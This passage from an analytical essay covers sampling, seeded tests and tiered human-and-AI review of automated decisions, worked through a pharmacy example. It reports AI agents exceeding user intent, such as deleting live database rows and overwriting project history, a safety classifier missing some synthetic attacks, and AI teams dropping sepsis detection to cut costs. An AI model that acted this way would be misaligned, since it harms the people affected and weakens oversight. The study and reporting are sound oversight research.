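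A fixed-size sample catches a smaller share of harmful decisions as volume grows. If the pharmacy made 100 million decisions a day with the same error rate and sample size, it would make 1,000 harmful decisions a day and still find about one every 100 days. It would estimate the error rate as accurately as before, but the share of harmful decisions it found would be a hundredth of what it was.

A long run without errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30. This limit is the error rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n =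 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. Someone who finds no typos in 20 pages can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one.

If the pharmacy's checkers find nothing harmful for 30 days, they have 30,000 clean checks, and the upper bound is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At a million decisions a day, that still allows up to about 100 harmful decisions a day. If the true number is 10 a day, the probability of a clean month is 74%.

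The pharmacy needs 300 clean days to lower the bound to 10 harmful decisions a day, and more than eight years of clean days to lower it to one. These figures also assume the system stays the same. After a major software update, the old checks may provide little evidence about the new version, and the pharmacy has to start counting again.

The bound is easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose ten branches of a pharmacy each have 300 clean checks. The bound for each branch is 1%, and averaging the ten bounds gives 1% for the whole company. But the company has 3,000 clean checks, so its bound is 0.1% if the branches run the same system. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, and the bounds can also mislead people who compare treatments. Even if neither system had been seen to fail, a new one with 300 clean checks would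 seem ten times as dangerous as an old one with 3,000.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with existing knowledge, such as how often similar systems fail, and then using the whole range of plausible failure rates. This is better for choosing between two systems if the existing knowledge is sound. But an operator that wants to look safe can choose optimistic assumptions, which would largely determine the result because so few failures have been observed. The cruder bound is harder to manipulate in a public claim about safety.

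### Checking risky decisions more often

Risk-weighted sampling, which checks risky decisions more often, can find more rare errors with the same staff. In the death benefits audit, early tests suggested that the software made more mistakes when the cause of death was hypertension. VA OIG therefore checked 80 of about 1,000 hypertension decisions and 80 of about 7,500 others, so each hypertension decision was about seven times as likely to be checked.

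A sample like this over-represents the risky group, so each error in it has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated number of errors = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all errors found

After adjustments for cases outside the audit's scope, each hypertension decision in the sample represented about 12 decisions and each of the others about 89. The auditors found nine decisions that led to wrong payments and estimated 418 in the whole group. These weights imply that five of the nine involved hypertension. If all nine had, the estimate would have been about 111.

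Even with this design, the 160 checks found only nine errors, too few to estimate the number of wrong payments precisely, although the checks were enough to settle the question about the evidence lists. The 90% confidence interval ran from 124 to 713 decisions, with the upper end almost six times the lower, and from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. VA OIG therefore reported only minimums, of 2% of decisions and $2.7 million.

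Risk-weighting could help the pharmacy far more if the pharmacy has a good way to tell which decisions are risky. Suppose a screening program labels 10,000 of the million daily decisions as high-risk, and these include eight of the ten harmful ones. The pharmacy uses 900 of its 1,000 checks on this group and picks the other 100 at random from the remaining 990,000 decisions. It then finds a harmful decision in the high-risk group about every day and a half, whereas 1,000 checks picked at random from all the decisions would find a harmful one about every 100 days. To estimate the total number of harmful decisions, the pharmacy counts each one it finds in the high-risk group as about 11, because it checks 9% of that group.

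The 100 random checks give low-risk decisions a chance of selection, though they would find one of the two remaining harmful decisions only about once every 13 years. Without these checks, no weighting could correct for the exclusion of low-risk decisions, and selective feedback would hide any errors among them.

Random checks mainly help detect when the screening program's assumptions have failed. If an update introduced an error into 1% of the supposedly low-risk decisions, 100 random checks a day would have a 63% chance of finding it on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. Checks limited to the high-risk group might never find it.

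Some samples include extra cases of one kind for reasons other than risk. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019), a document about American unemployment insurance, describes quarterly samples with equal numbers of decisions about how someone left a job and decisions about other questions. This lets officials judge both kinds about equally well, even if one is much more common. Calculating a single error rate for the whole program then requires weighting the results by how common each kind is.

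### Testing the reviewers

All these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every wrong decision they check. A service can test this by mixing seeded cases, whose right answers are known, in with real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of near misses. For real past cases, experts first establish the right answers with plenty of time and resources. The operator then compares the experts' answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

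The share of bad seeded cases that reviewers let through estimates their miss rate, which can be used to correct the other figures. If reviewers find eight errors in a sample and miss 20% of seeded errors, the sample probably contained about ten. If they miss half, the upper bound after the pharmacy's clean month doubles from 100 harmful decisions a day to 200.

Seeded cases should include acceptable decisions as well as errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. The false alarm rate can be measured only on acceptable decisions. The test needs a fair number of both kinds. Even with 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points.

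When serious errors are rare, almost all the ones a reviewer sees will be seeded. If the pharmacy adds ten harmful seeded cases a day, its checkers will see 1,000 of them for every real one. This may help them stay alert, since they could otherwise work for months without seeing a harmful error. But they may also learn to recognize the seeded cases, because invented patients tend to have tidier records than real ones. Replays of real cases are probably a better test, provided that the checkers don't remember them.

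The larger weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of failure they already know about. A pharmacist who catches every planted overdose may still miss a drug interaction that nobody has described. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore presents the test as a measure of known failures. The advice is sensible, but the paper gives no results from services that have followed it.

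### Quality review of veterans' appeals

The best evidence on whether sampling improves decisions comes from programs in which people review other people's decisions. A veteran who disagrees with a benefits decision can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and then to a specialized court. The court can reverse the Board's decision or remand it (send it back for more work). In 1998 the Board set up a quality review program. It randomly selected draft decisions for a team of experienced attorneys, who looked for legal errors and sent the judge a memo about any they found. The judge could then correct the draft before it became final.

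The random selection amounted to an experiment, since reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way and any later difference between them would be due to the review. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), including David Ames, who had run the review office, used this random selection to study nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the program covered 5% to 10% of drafts. The study found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. With so many cases, the sample was probably not too small to detect such an effect.

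A better explanation is that the reviewers flagged too few errors. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, reports that the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate for the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them.

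The Board had a reason to be lenient, because every error the reviewers recorded lowered the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was between 91% and 95%. Ames said in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the program to reassure Congress, and that the program "failed on its own terms".

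The court's figures probably exaggerate how often the Board reaches the wrong result. Veterans are more likely to appeal weak decisions than sound ones, and the Board says they appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. The court usually remands a case because the Board explained its decision badly. The Board says the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) finds little evidence that remands over poor explanations lead to benefits for the individual veteran. Still, the program's purpose was to reduce remands, and a veteran whose case goes back has to wait longer whatever the final result.

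This comparison cannot detect whether a judge learned from a memo about one case and wrote better decisions in all later ones, because reviewed and unreviewed cases would then improve together. The Board had no good evidence of this benefit either. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the Board had not systematically assessed whether its feedback and training reduced errors, and did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers found. GAO reports that the Board has since begun requiring judges to reply to each memo in writing.

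In 2023 the Board checked about 300 drafts a month, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points each month and 1.5 over a year. But its reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", so the estimate of accuracy left out any errors they thought were debatable. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have left those errors out.

The pharmacy would face the same temptation if it employed the people who count its errors and then advertised the count. It could reduce the temptation by letting an outside body define what counts as an error, draw the sample and plant the test cases. Ames and colleagues likewise conclude that internal management must be combined with outside intervention and oversight.

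### When the correction comes too late

Sampling can correct a system without helping the person whose case revealed the fault. If a pharmacist finds a harmful decision the next morning, the patient may already have taken the medicine, though future patients benefit if the pharmacy fixes the cause. In the example, the pharmacist also checks only about one in 1,000 patients' cases.

Checking a sample of decisions before they take effect, as the Board did with its drafts, can protect the people in the sample but does nothing directly for everyone else. If reviewers check only one decision in a thousand, any particular patient is unlikely to be protected.

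Correcting decisions afterwards works best when the loss is money. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* describes an audit of software that handled burial benefits. From a sample of 150 claims, the auditors estimated that about 2,000 survivors had been underpaid by an average of roughly $950 each, mainly because the software had no proper rules for the cost of transporting a veteran's body. By September 2025 the department had corrected its policy and its software.

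Neither of the audit's two recommendations called for finding and paying those 2,000 people, though. To repair past harm, somebody has to search all the earlier records for the fault that the sample revealed. Sampling has an advantage over appeals here, because the search can find survivors who don't know that they were entitled to transport costs and so are unlikely to complain. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related argument that due process in courts has to cover the institutional means of getting decisions right at scale, as well as the procedural opportunities of litigants who are able to use them.

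Even a payment can come too late. Ho and colleagues' work drew attention to veterans who waited an average of seven years for a disputed claim to be resolved. The inspector general estimated that in one quarter of 2016, 7% of cases counted as "resolved" because the veteran had died while waiting. Back pay can't restore a home lost during the wait, either. This is one reason for the legal principle, set out in *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing*, that a government must offer a hearing before it takes away a protected right. It is a further question whether everyone affected by a machine's decision has a similar claim to individual review.

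For the pharmacy, much depends on how soon the checks happen. If a pharmacist finds a harmful month-long prescription on the first evening, a phone call may prevent most of the harm, and a search of that day's records may identify other patients to call. If a single dose causes an injury, compensation can support the patient or the family but cannot undo it. The pharmacy therefore has to stop such a dose before handing it over, even if years of sampling suggest that the mistake almost never happens.

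## Passing cases through machine reviewers before people

To stop a dangerous dose before the patient takes it, the pharmacy has to check every request before handing anything over. At six minutes each, a million checks would take pharmacists 100,000 hours a day, so machines have to do most of them. In tiered review, cases go through successive stages, usually automated ones first, and people see only what the earlier stages pass on. The pharmacy could use four stages:

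1. Fixed rules compare each request with the patient's record and a list of drug interactions. They flag the request if the medicine is urgent and a possible interaction is unresolved.
2. An AI reviewer reads the full record of each flagged case, including doctors' notes that the rules can't interpret. It drops the case if it finds no real conflict, for instance because last week's blood test ruled the interaction out.
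3. A pharmacist examines the remaining cases and decides most of them.
4. A specialist, or a panel of several people, takes the cases that the pharmacist finds too hard.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a similar design for medicine, but with several grades of AI model. Cheap models sort the cases, mid-range models screen them, and the most capable models judge the ambiguous or risky ones before any person does. They warn that sending cases straight from a mid-range model to human reviewers would overload them with false alarms. They haven't tested the design, but simple arithmetic supports the warning.

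### What each stage passes on

The earlier staffing figures were based on the assumption that the pharmacy's software recognizes all 1,000 of the day's norm conflicts and flags nothing else. Suppose instead that the fixed rules catch 90% of the conflicts, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Also suppose that the AI reviewer catches 90% of the conflicts that reach it, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Point in the process | Real conflicts | Requests without a conflict | Total |
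|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the fixed rules | 900 | 3,996 | 4,896 |
| Passed to pharmacists by the AI reviewer | 810 | 200 | 1,010 |

Harmless requests outnumber conflicts by 999 to 1, so even a false alarm rate of 0.4% leaves more than four false alarms for every real conflict after the rules have run. If all 4,896 flagged cases went to people, the pharmacy would need about 102 pharmacists a day. The AI reviewer cuts the caseload to 1,010, which takes about 21 pharmacists a total of 101 hours. If the pharmacists pass 5% of those cases to specialists who spend half an hour on each, the specialists need another 25 hours a day.

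However, no person reviews 190 of the conflicts. The rules miss 100 and the AI reviewer drops another 90, so two stages that each miss 10% of the conflicts they receive together miss 19%. If the service dispenses whatever it hasn't flagged, those 190 patients get their medicine without a person deciding that their need outweighs the risk.

The AI reviewer's mistakes are much easier to find afterwards than the rules' mistakes. The AI reviewer drops 3,886 cases a day, and about one in 43 is a real conflict, so a pharmacist who checks 100 dropped cases will find about two. The rules clear 995,104 requests, and only about one in 10,000 is a conflict, so a pharmacist who checks 100 a day would find about one conflict every 100 days. A pharmacy with money to improve only one stage should therefore probably choose the rules.

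The AI reviewer could also check the requests that the rules clear, so that a flag from either stage sends a case to a pharmacist. If the two stages err independently, only 10 conflicts a day would get past both. But at a false alarm rate of 5%, the AI reviewer would flag almost 50,000 harmless requests that the rules had cleared. Pharmacists would receive nearly 55,000 cases a day, and the pharmacy would need more than 1,100 pharmacists to review them. With so many requests, this arrangement is affordable only if the AI reviewer hardly ever raises a false alarm.

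### When the stages share blind spots

These sums assume that the AI reviewer is just as accurate on cases the rules got wrong as on any others. That is unlikely if both rely on the same faulty drug record. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AI models accept the same false claim. It applies equally to two stages that miss the same conflict:

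share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two stages' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If both stages miss exactly the same cases, ρ is 1.

The table below applies the formula to the pharmacy. It keeps each stage's overall accuracy fixed and assumes that false alarms are as strongly correlated as misses.

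| Correlation | Conflicts that both stages miss | Conflicts that at least one stage misses | Cases for pharmacists if both stages must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 190 | 1,010 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 181 | 2,393 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 172 | 3,776 |

An AI reviewer meant to catch conflicts that the rules miss is less useful if it tends to miss the same ones. When the correlation between the two stages' misses is 0.2, nearly three times as many conflicts get past both stages as a manager would calculate by multiplying the two miss rates. At a correlation of 1, the reviewer would catch none of the 100 conflicts that the rules miss.

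When both stages must flag a case, shared blind spots slightly reduce the number of conflicts that reach nobody, toward 100, because the two stages miss some of the same ones. But the AI reviewer also repeats many of the rules' false alarms instead of removing them. At a correlation of 0.2, it removes less than a quarter of the flagged cases, and the pharmacy needs almost four times as many pharmacists as planned.

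Correlations of this size are realistic for AI models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of true and false claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three leading models forecasting 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

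Buying the second model from a different developer helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the activations. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. Other good models may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that a better AI reviewer still makes.

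A pharmacy can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The pharmacy could similarly ask two models whether an interaction is resolved and, separately, whether it is unresolved. Counting these contradictions gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently believe the same falsehood. People have to check cases on which the models agree to find those errors.

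### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Some of the most detailed figures on an automated reviewer in daily use come from Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask for approval first. In "auto mode", a tiered system replaces most of these requests. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. An AI model called a classifier allows or blocks every other action. It makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons at greater length about anything it flagged. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

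The earlier figures, from March 2026, show the same tradeoff as the pharmacy example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%, but on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share wrongly allowed from 6.6% to 17%.

In August 2026 Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

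Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance didn't change with session length.

Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Some commands probably looked harmless, so people and machines can also miss the same dangers. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

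The study's testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Each saw only one planted command, and Anthropic chose a type that its classifier is designed to block. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers. The study therefore shows that a classifier beats people who approve requests out of habit, but not that it beats a careful expert. Experienced users may also catch problems by watching an agent's overall progress, which this test didn't measure.

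Data from ordinary use suggest that the habit is real. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out a single action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, though they may do so because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more when they get a few substantial choices than when they get hundreds of small ones. The pharmacy could apply this by asking a pharmacist to judge a patient's whole treatment once, instead of approving each step of filling the prescription.

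Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. This supports the tester study with evidence from real work. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for ordinary use.

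Apollo Research, a safety firm that worked with Anthropic on the tests, found that the classifier missed 12% of a set of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because fewer interruptions make its agent more useful. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. It made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August and announced in October that it would extend the mode to most Claude apps. However, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

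### AI agents in a medical hierarchy

Several AI reviewers can also form a hierarchy. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) models one on a hospital, where a nurse refers a difficult case to a physician, who refers it to a specialist. One AI agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns up to six medical agents to three tiers. Each medical agent rates the risk, gives its confidence in that rating and recommends whether to escalate. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back. The system can also request a human doctor.

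The hierarchy beat the other systems in the study on four of five medical safety tests. Removing the lowest tier hurt performance the most. Putting the most capable models in the lowest tier and cheaper ones above worked almost as well as using the most capable models everywhere, while the reverse order did worse. This is consistent with the pharmacy example, where a conflict that the fixed rules miss is almost impossible to find later.

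Kim and colleagues also found that the system tended to request a human when its agents were more confident. They call this counterintuitive, because designers usually set escalation thresholds by the machine's uncertainty. But the agents were rating their confidence in their assessment of the risk, so an agent that is 95% sure that a case is critical has a good reason to call a doctor. Most requests with confidence above 90% concerned cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. A system that escalated only when it was unsure would not have called a doctor for many of these cases.

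Six doctors then reviewed the system's work on 20 triage cases. With their feedback, the number of correct answers rose from eight (40%) to 12 (60%), and no correct answer became wrong. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own, so people and machine together did better than either alone, though the system gained only four cases. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. If experts can't agree on that, a single human reviewer at the top of the hierarchy gives less assurance than it might appear to.

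### What overload does to a machine auditor

Machine reviewers can also run out of capacity, for instance when each review costs money or takes time. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a disaster in which AI agents decided which patients got scarce hospital beds. The patients came in pairs that were identical except for one irrelevant attribute, such as nationality or religion, so any difference in treatment within a pair was a sign of bias. Some agents assessed the patients, others allocated the beds, and two auditors reviewed the decisions.

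When the auditors had unlimited capacity, they reviewed every biased decision and caught 81.6% of them. When they could make only one review per step of simulated time, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased decisions and caught 85.7% of those, so their judgment hadn't declined. The share of biased decisions that went undetected rose from 18.4% to 43.8%, almost entirely because the auditors didn't reach many of them.

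A gap in coverage differs from what happened to Anthropic's testers, who saw every request but stopped noticing the dangerous ones. An operator can measure the gap by counting unreviewed decisions. That count doesn't show a decline in a person's attention, so the operator needs seeded cases to detect it.

Arslan then reran the overloaded simulation, but had the auditors review the riskiest decisions first instead of in order of arrival. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7% with no extra capacity. The share of biased decisions the auditors caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The original coverage of 65.6%, for example, matches 21 reviews of 32 biased decisions. All the agents ran on the same small, older model, GPT-4o-mini. The result is a good reason to sort an audit queue by risk, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

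The same study supports separating the reviewer from the decision-maker. When a single agent audited its own decisions, it flagged fewer than 1% of them under any of five policies, including fairness and accurate reasoning. Separate auditors using the same model flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy. This suggests that a reviewer can be useful even if it has the same training as the decision-maker, as long as it didn't make the decision itself.

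### A randomized trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that a machine can direct human attention safely comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every scan. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a system in which an AI model first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

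*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main analyses. Radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI, which implies that about one scan in eight got a second reader. They also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the system missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) therefore includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, in the trial's final results. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The trial aimed to show that the rate with the AI was no more than 20% higher, and it succeeded. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and the false alarm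 rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers among women screened with AI support and 93 among those screened without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The trial shows that AI cut the reading workload by almost half without a serious loss of safety. It didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

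MASAI is weaker evidence for the tiered review that the pharmacy needs. A radiologist still read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. Halving the work would still leave the pharmacy with tens of thousands of hours of checks a day. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a type of screening design that goes further, in which the AI determines how many people, if any, read a scan. MASAI's results don't show that leaving out the last human reader would be safe.

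The AI and the radiologists don't miss all the same cancers. In the Norwegian comparison of AI versions, the older version, which MASAI also used, gave the highest score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. The newer version gave the highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found (93.5%, compared with 87.1%), but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, some of which may not have been visible on the scan at all. A pharmacy that tests a new AI reviewer only on conflicts its pharmacists have already found could see a similar improvement and wrongly conclude that the reviewer also catches more of the conflicts they miss.

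People also judge cases less independently when they can see the machine's opinion. Sánchez reports that, in smaller studies, people read scans much less accurately when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A pharmacist who sees "probably safe" at the top of a file may repeat the AI reviewer's mistake. The pharmacy could hide the AI's conclusion until the pharmacist has recorded a first view, though this would take extra time.

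### When every agent leaves safety to another

Adding reviewers can also weaken everyone's sense of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the single agents and the teams had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

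The program could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average cost per patient was at least $1,445, even if the program gave no unnecessary treatment. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

Teams usually missed more sepsis cases than single agents did, in order to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the teams' detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so an operator can't predict a team's behavior from the model's general ability.

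Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often. When they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

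Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring programmers to escalate any safety concern to the manager. The escalation rule probably fell short because agents can escalate only what they notice, and most looked only at their own part. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to give one agent the job of meeting them, with the authority to change anyone's work. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

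The pharmacy's stages could fail in the same way. The fixed rules might be loose because an AI reviewer comes next, and the AI reviewer might drop doubtful cases because the rules were supposed to be strict. Each stage could meet its own 90% target with nobody responsible for the 190 conflicts that get past both. Someone should therefore be responsible for that total and have the power to change any stage.

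### Whether the machine has replaced escalation

The central objection to tiered review is that it lets a machine settle conflicts between values that escalation was meant to bring to a person. By definition, no rule determines which duty prevails in the 90 conflicts that the AI reviewer drops. If the service then dispenses the medicine, it has put the duty to supply first. The objection would still apply if the machine had better judgment than the pharmacists, because it is about who has the authority to decide.

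Defenders can reply that the AI reviewer only filters out cases that people have already settled in principle. Suppose the pharmacists have ruled that a life-saving antibiotic takes priority over a risk of mild nausea. A machine that applies the ruling to the next patient isn't choosing between values. This is a good reply for most of the cases the AI reviewer drops. Of the 3,886 it drops each day, about 3,796 contain no norm conflict because the records show, for example, that there is no interaction or that the medicine can wait.

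The reply is weaker where the machine has to judge whether an earlier decision covers a new case. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An AI reviewer in the pharmacy could similarly treat the antibiotic ruling as permission to dispense any medicine that is urgently needed.

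Machines can also have trouble applying a principle that people have stated. In one test that Kim and colleagues used, their hierarchy had to choose the medical triage decision that matched a given value, such as fairness or avoiding risk, and it chose correctly about 62% of the time. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but the result shows that stating a principle doesn't guarantee the right decision in each case.

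The sepsis experiment is an even harder case for the defenders. People gave the agents two goals without ranking them and left the agents to balance the two. The same model struck a very different balance when it worked alone than when it worked in a team, and no person had chosen either balance. An organization could therefore change how its system treats patients by dividing the work differently, without realizing that it had made a moral decision.

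Sending every conflict to a pharmacist doesn't guarantee a considered decision either, because the pharmacist may approve requests out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did. But this is a reason to send pharmacists fewer false alarms, and the AI reviewer can filter those out without ranking the duties.

The pharmacy could let the AI reviewer drop a case only if it cites a fact that removes the conflict or a human ruling that covers the case. Pharmacists would check a sample of these citations, and every case without a citation would go to a person. The AI reviewer would then drop fewer cases. Suppose it passed on 99% of the conflicts that reached it instead of 90%, but also 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%. Pharmacists would receive about 1,690 cases a day, and the pharmacy would need 35 pharmacists instead of 21. The AI reviewer would wrongly drop nine conflicts a day instead of 90,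 though the fixed rules would still miss 100.

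## Letting one human ruling settle many cases

If an AI reviewer may drop a norm conflict only by citing a human ruling, it needs a supply of rulings, which escalation can provide. A pharmacist decides an escalated case and records the decision and the reason for it. Software applies that ruling to similar cases and escalates only the cases that no ruling covers. The pharmacists' workload then depends on the number of new kinds of conflict rather than the total number of conflicts.

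A pharmacist might rule that a life-saving antibiotic has priority over a risk of mild nausea. If this ruling applies to 40 patients a day, examining their cases one by one would take four hours. The ruling saves time on the first day even if the pharmacist spends an hour on it.

The pharmacist has to record the reason because a result alone doesn't show which other cases are similar. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing legal theory with the training of AI, cites an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat in church to teach his son to do the same, but the boy can't tell from the act alone which features of it to copy. A record showing only that the pharmacy supplied an antibiotic has the same problem, because the decision may have depended on the severity of the infection, the mildness of the nausea or the lack of an alternative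 drug.

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a system of this kind that they developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu to moderate posts. An AI model turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that already have a label, such as safe or high-risk. It counts only those of the 16 that are similar enough to the new post, and gives the new post their most common label. If none is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

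Every stored case in CaseLaw has its own similarity threshold. The threshold is higher where the risk is only implied, so that a veiled insult doesn't count against harmless posts that merely resemble it. In a test on posts that set men and women against each other, 86.8% of the posts that CaseLaw put in its most accurate risk category belonged there. An error rate of about one in eight may be tolerable for social media but not for medicines.

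### How fast the number of rulings grows

A simple model shows how much human work rulings could save. Assume that the number of different kinds of case grows as a power of the number of cases:

kinds of case = (number of cases)^b

This is an assumption, though the number of different words in a text grows with its length in roughly the same way. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in volume requires only ten times as many rulings, because the square root of 100 is 10. If b is 1, every case is new and needs its own ruling.

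The pharmacy has 365,000 norm conflicts in its first year, and the number of rulings it needs depends heavily on b:

| b | Rulings in the first year | Increase if volume grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 604 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | about 7,800 | 25 times |
| 0.9 | about 101,000 | 63 times |
| 1 | 365,000 | 100 times |

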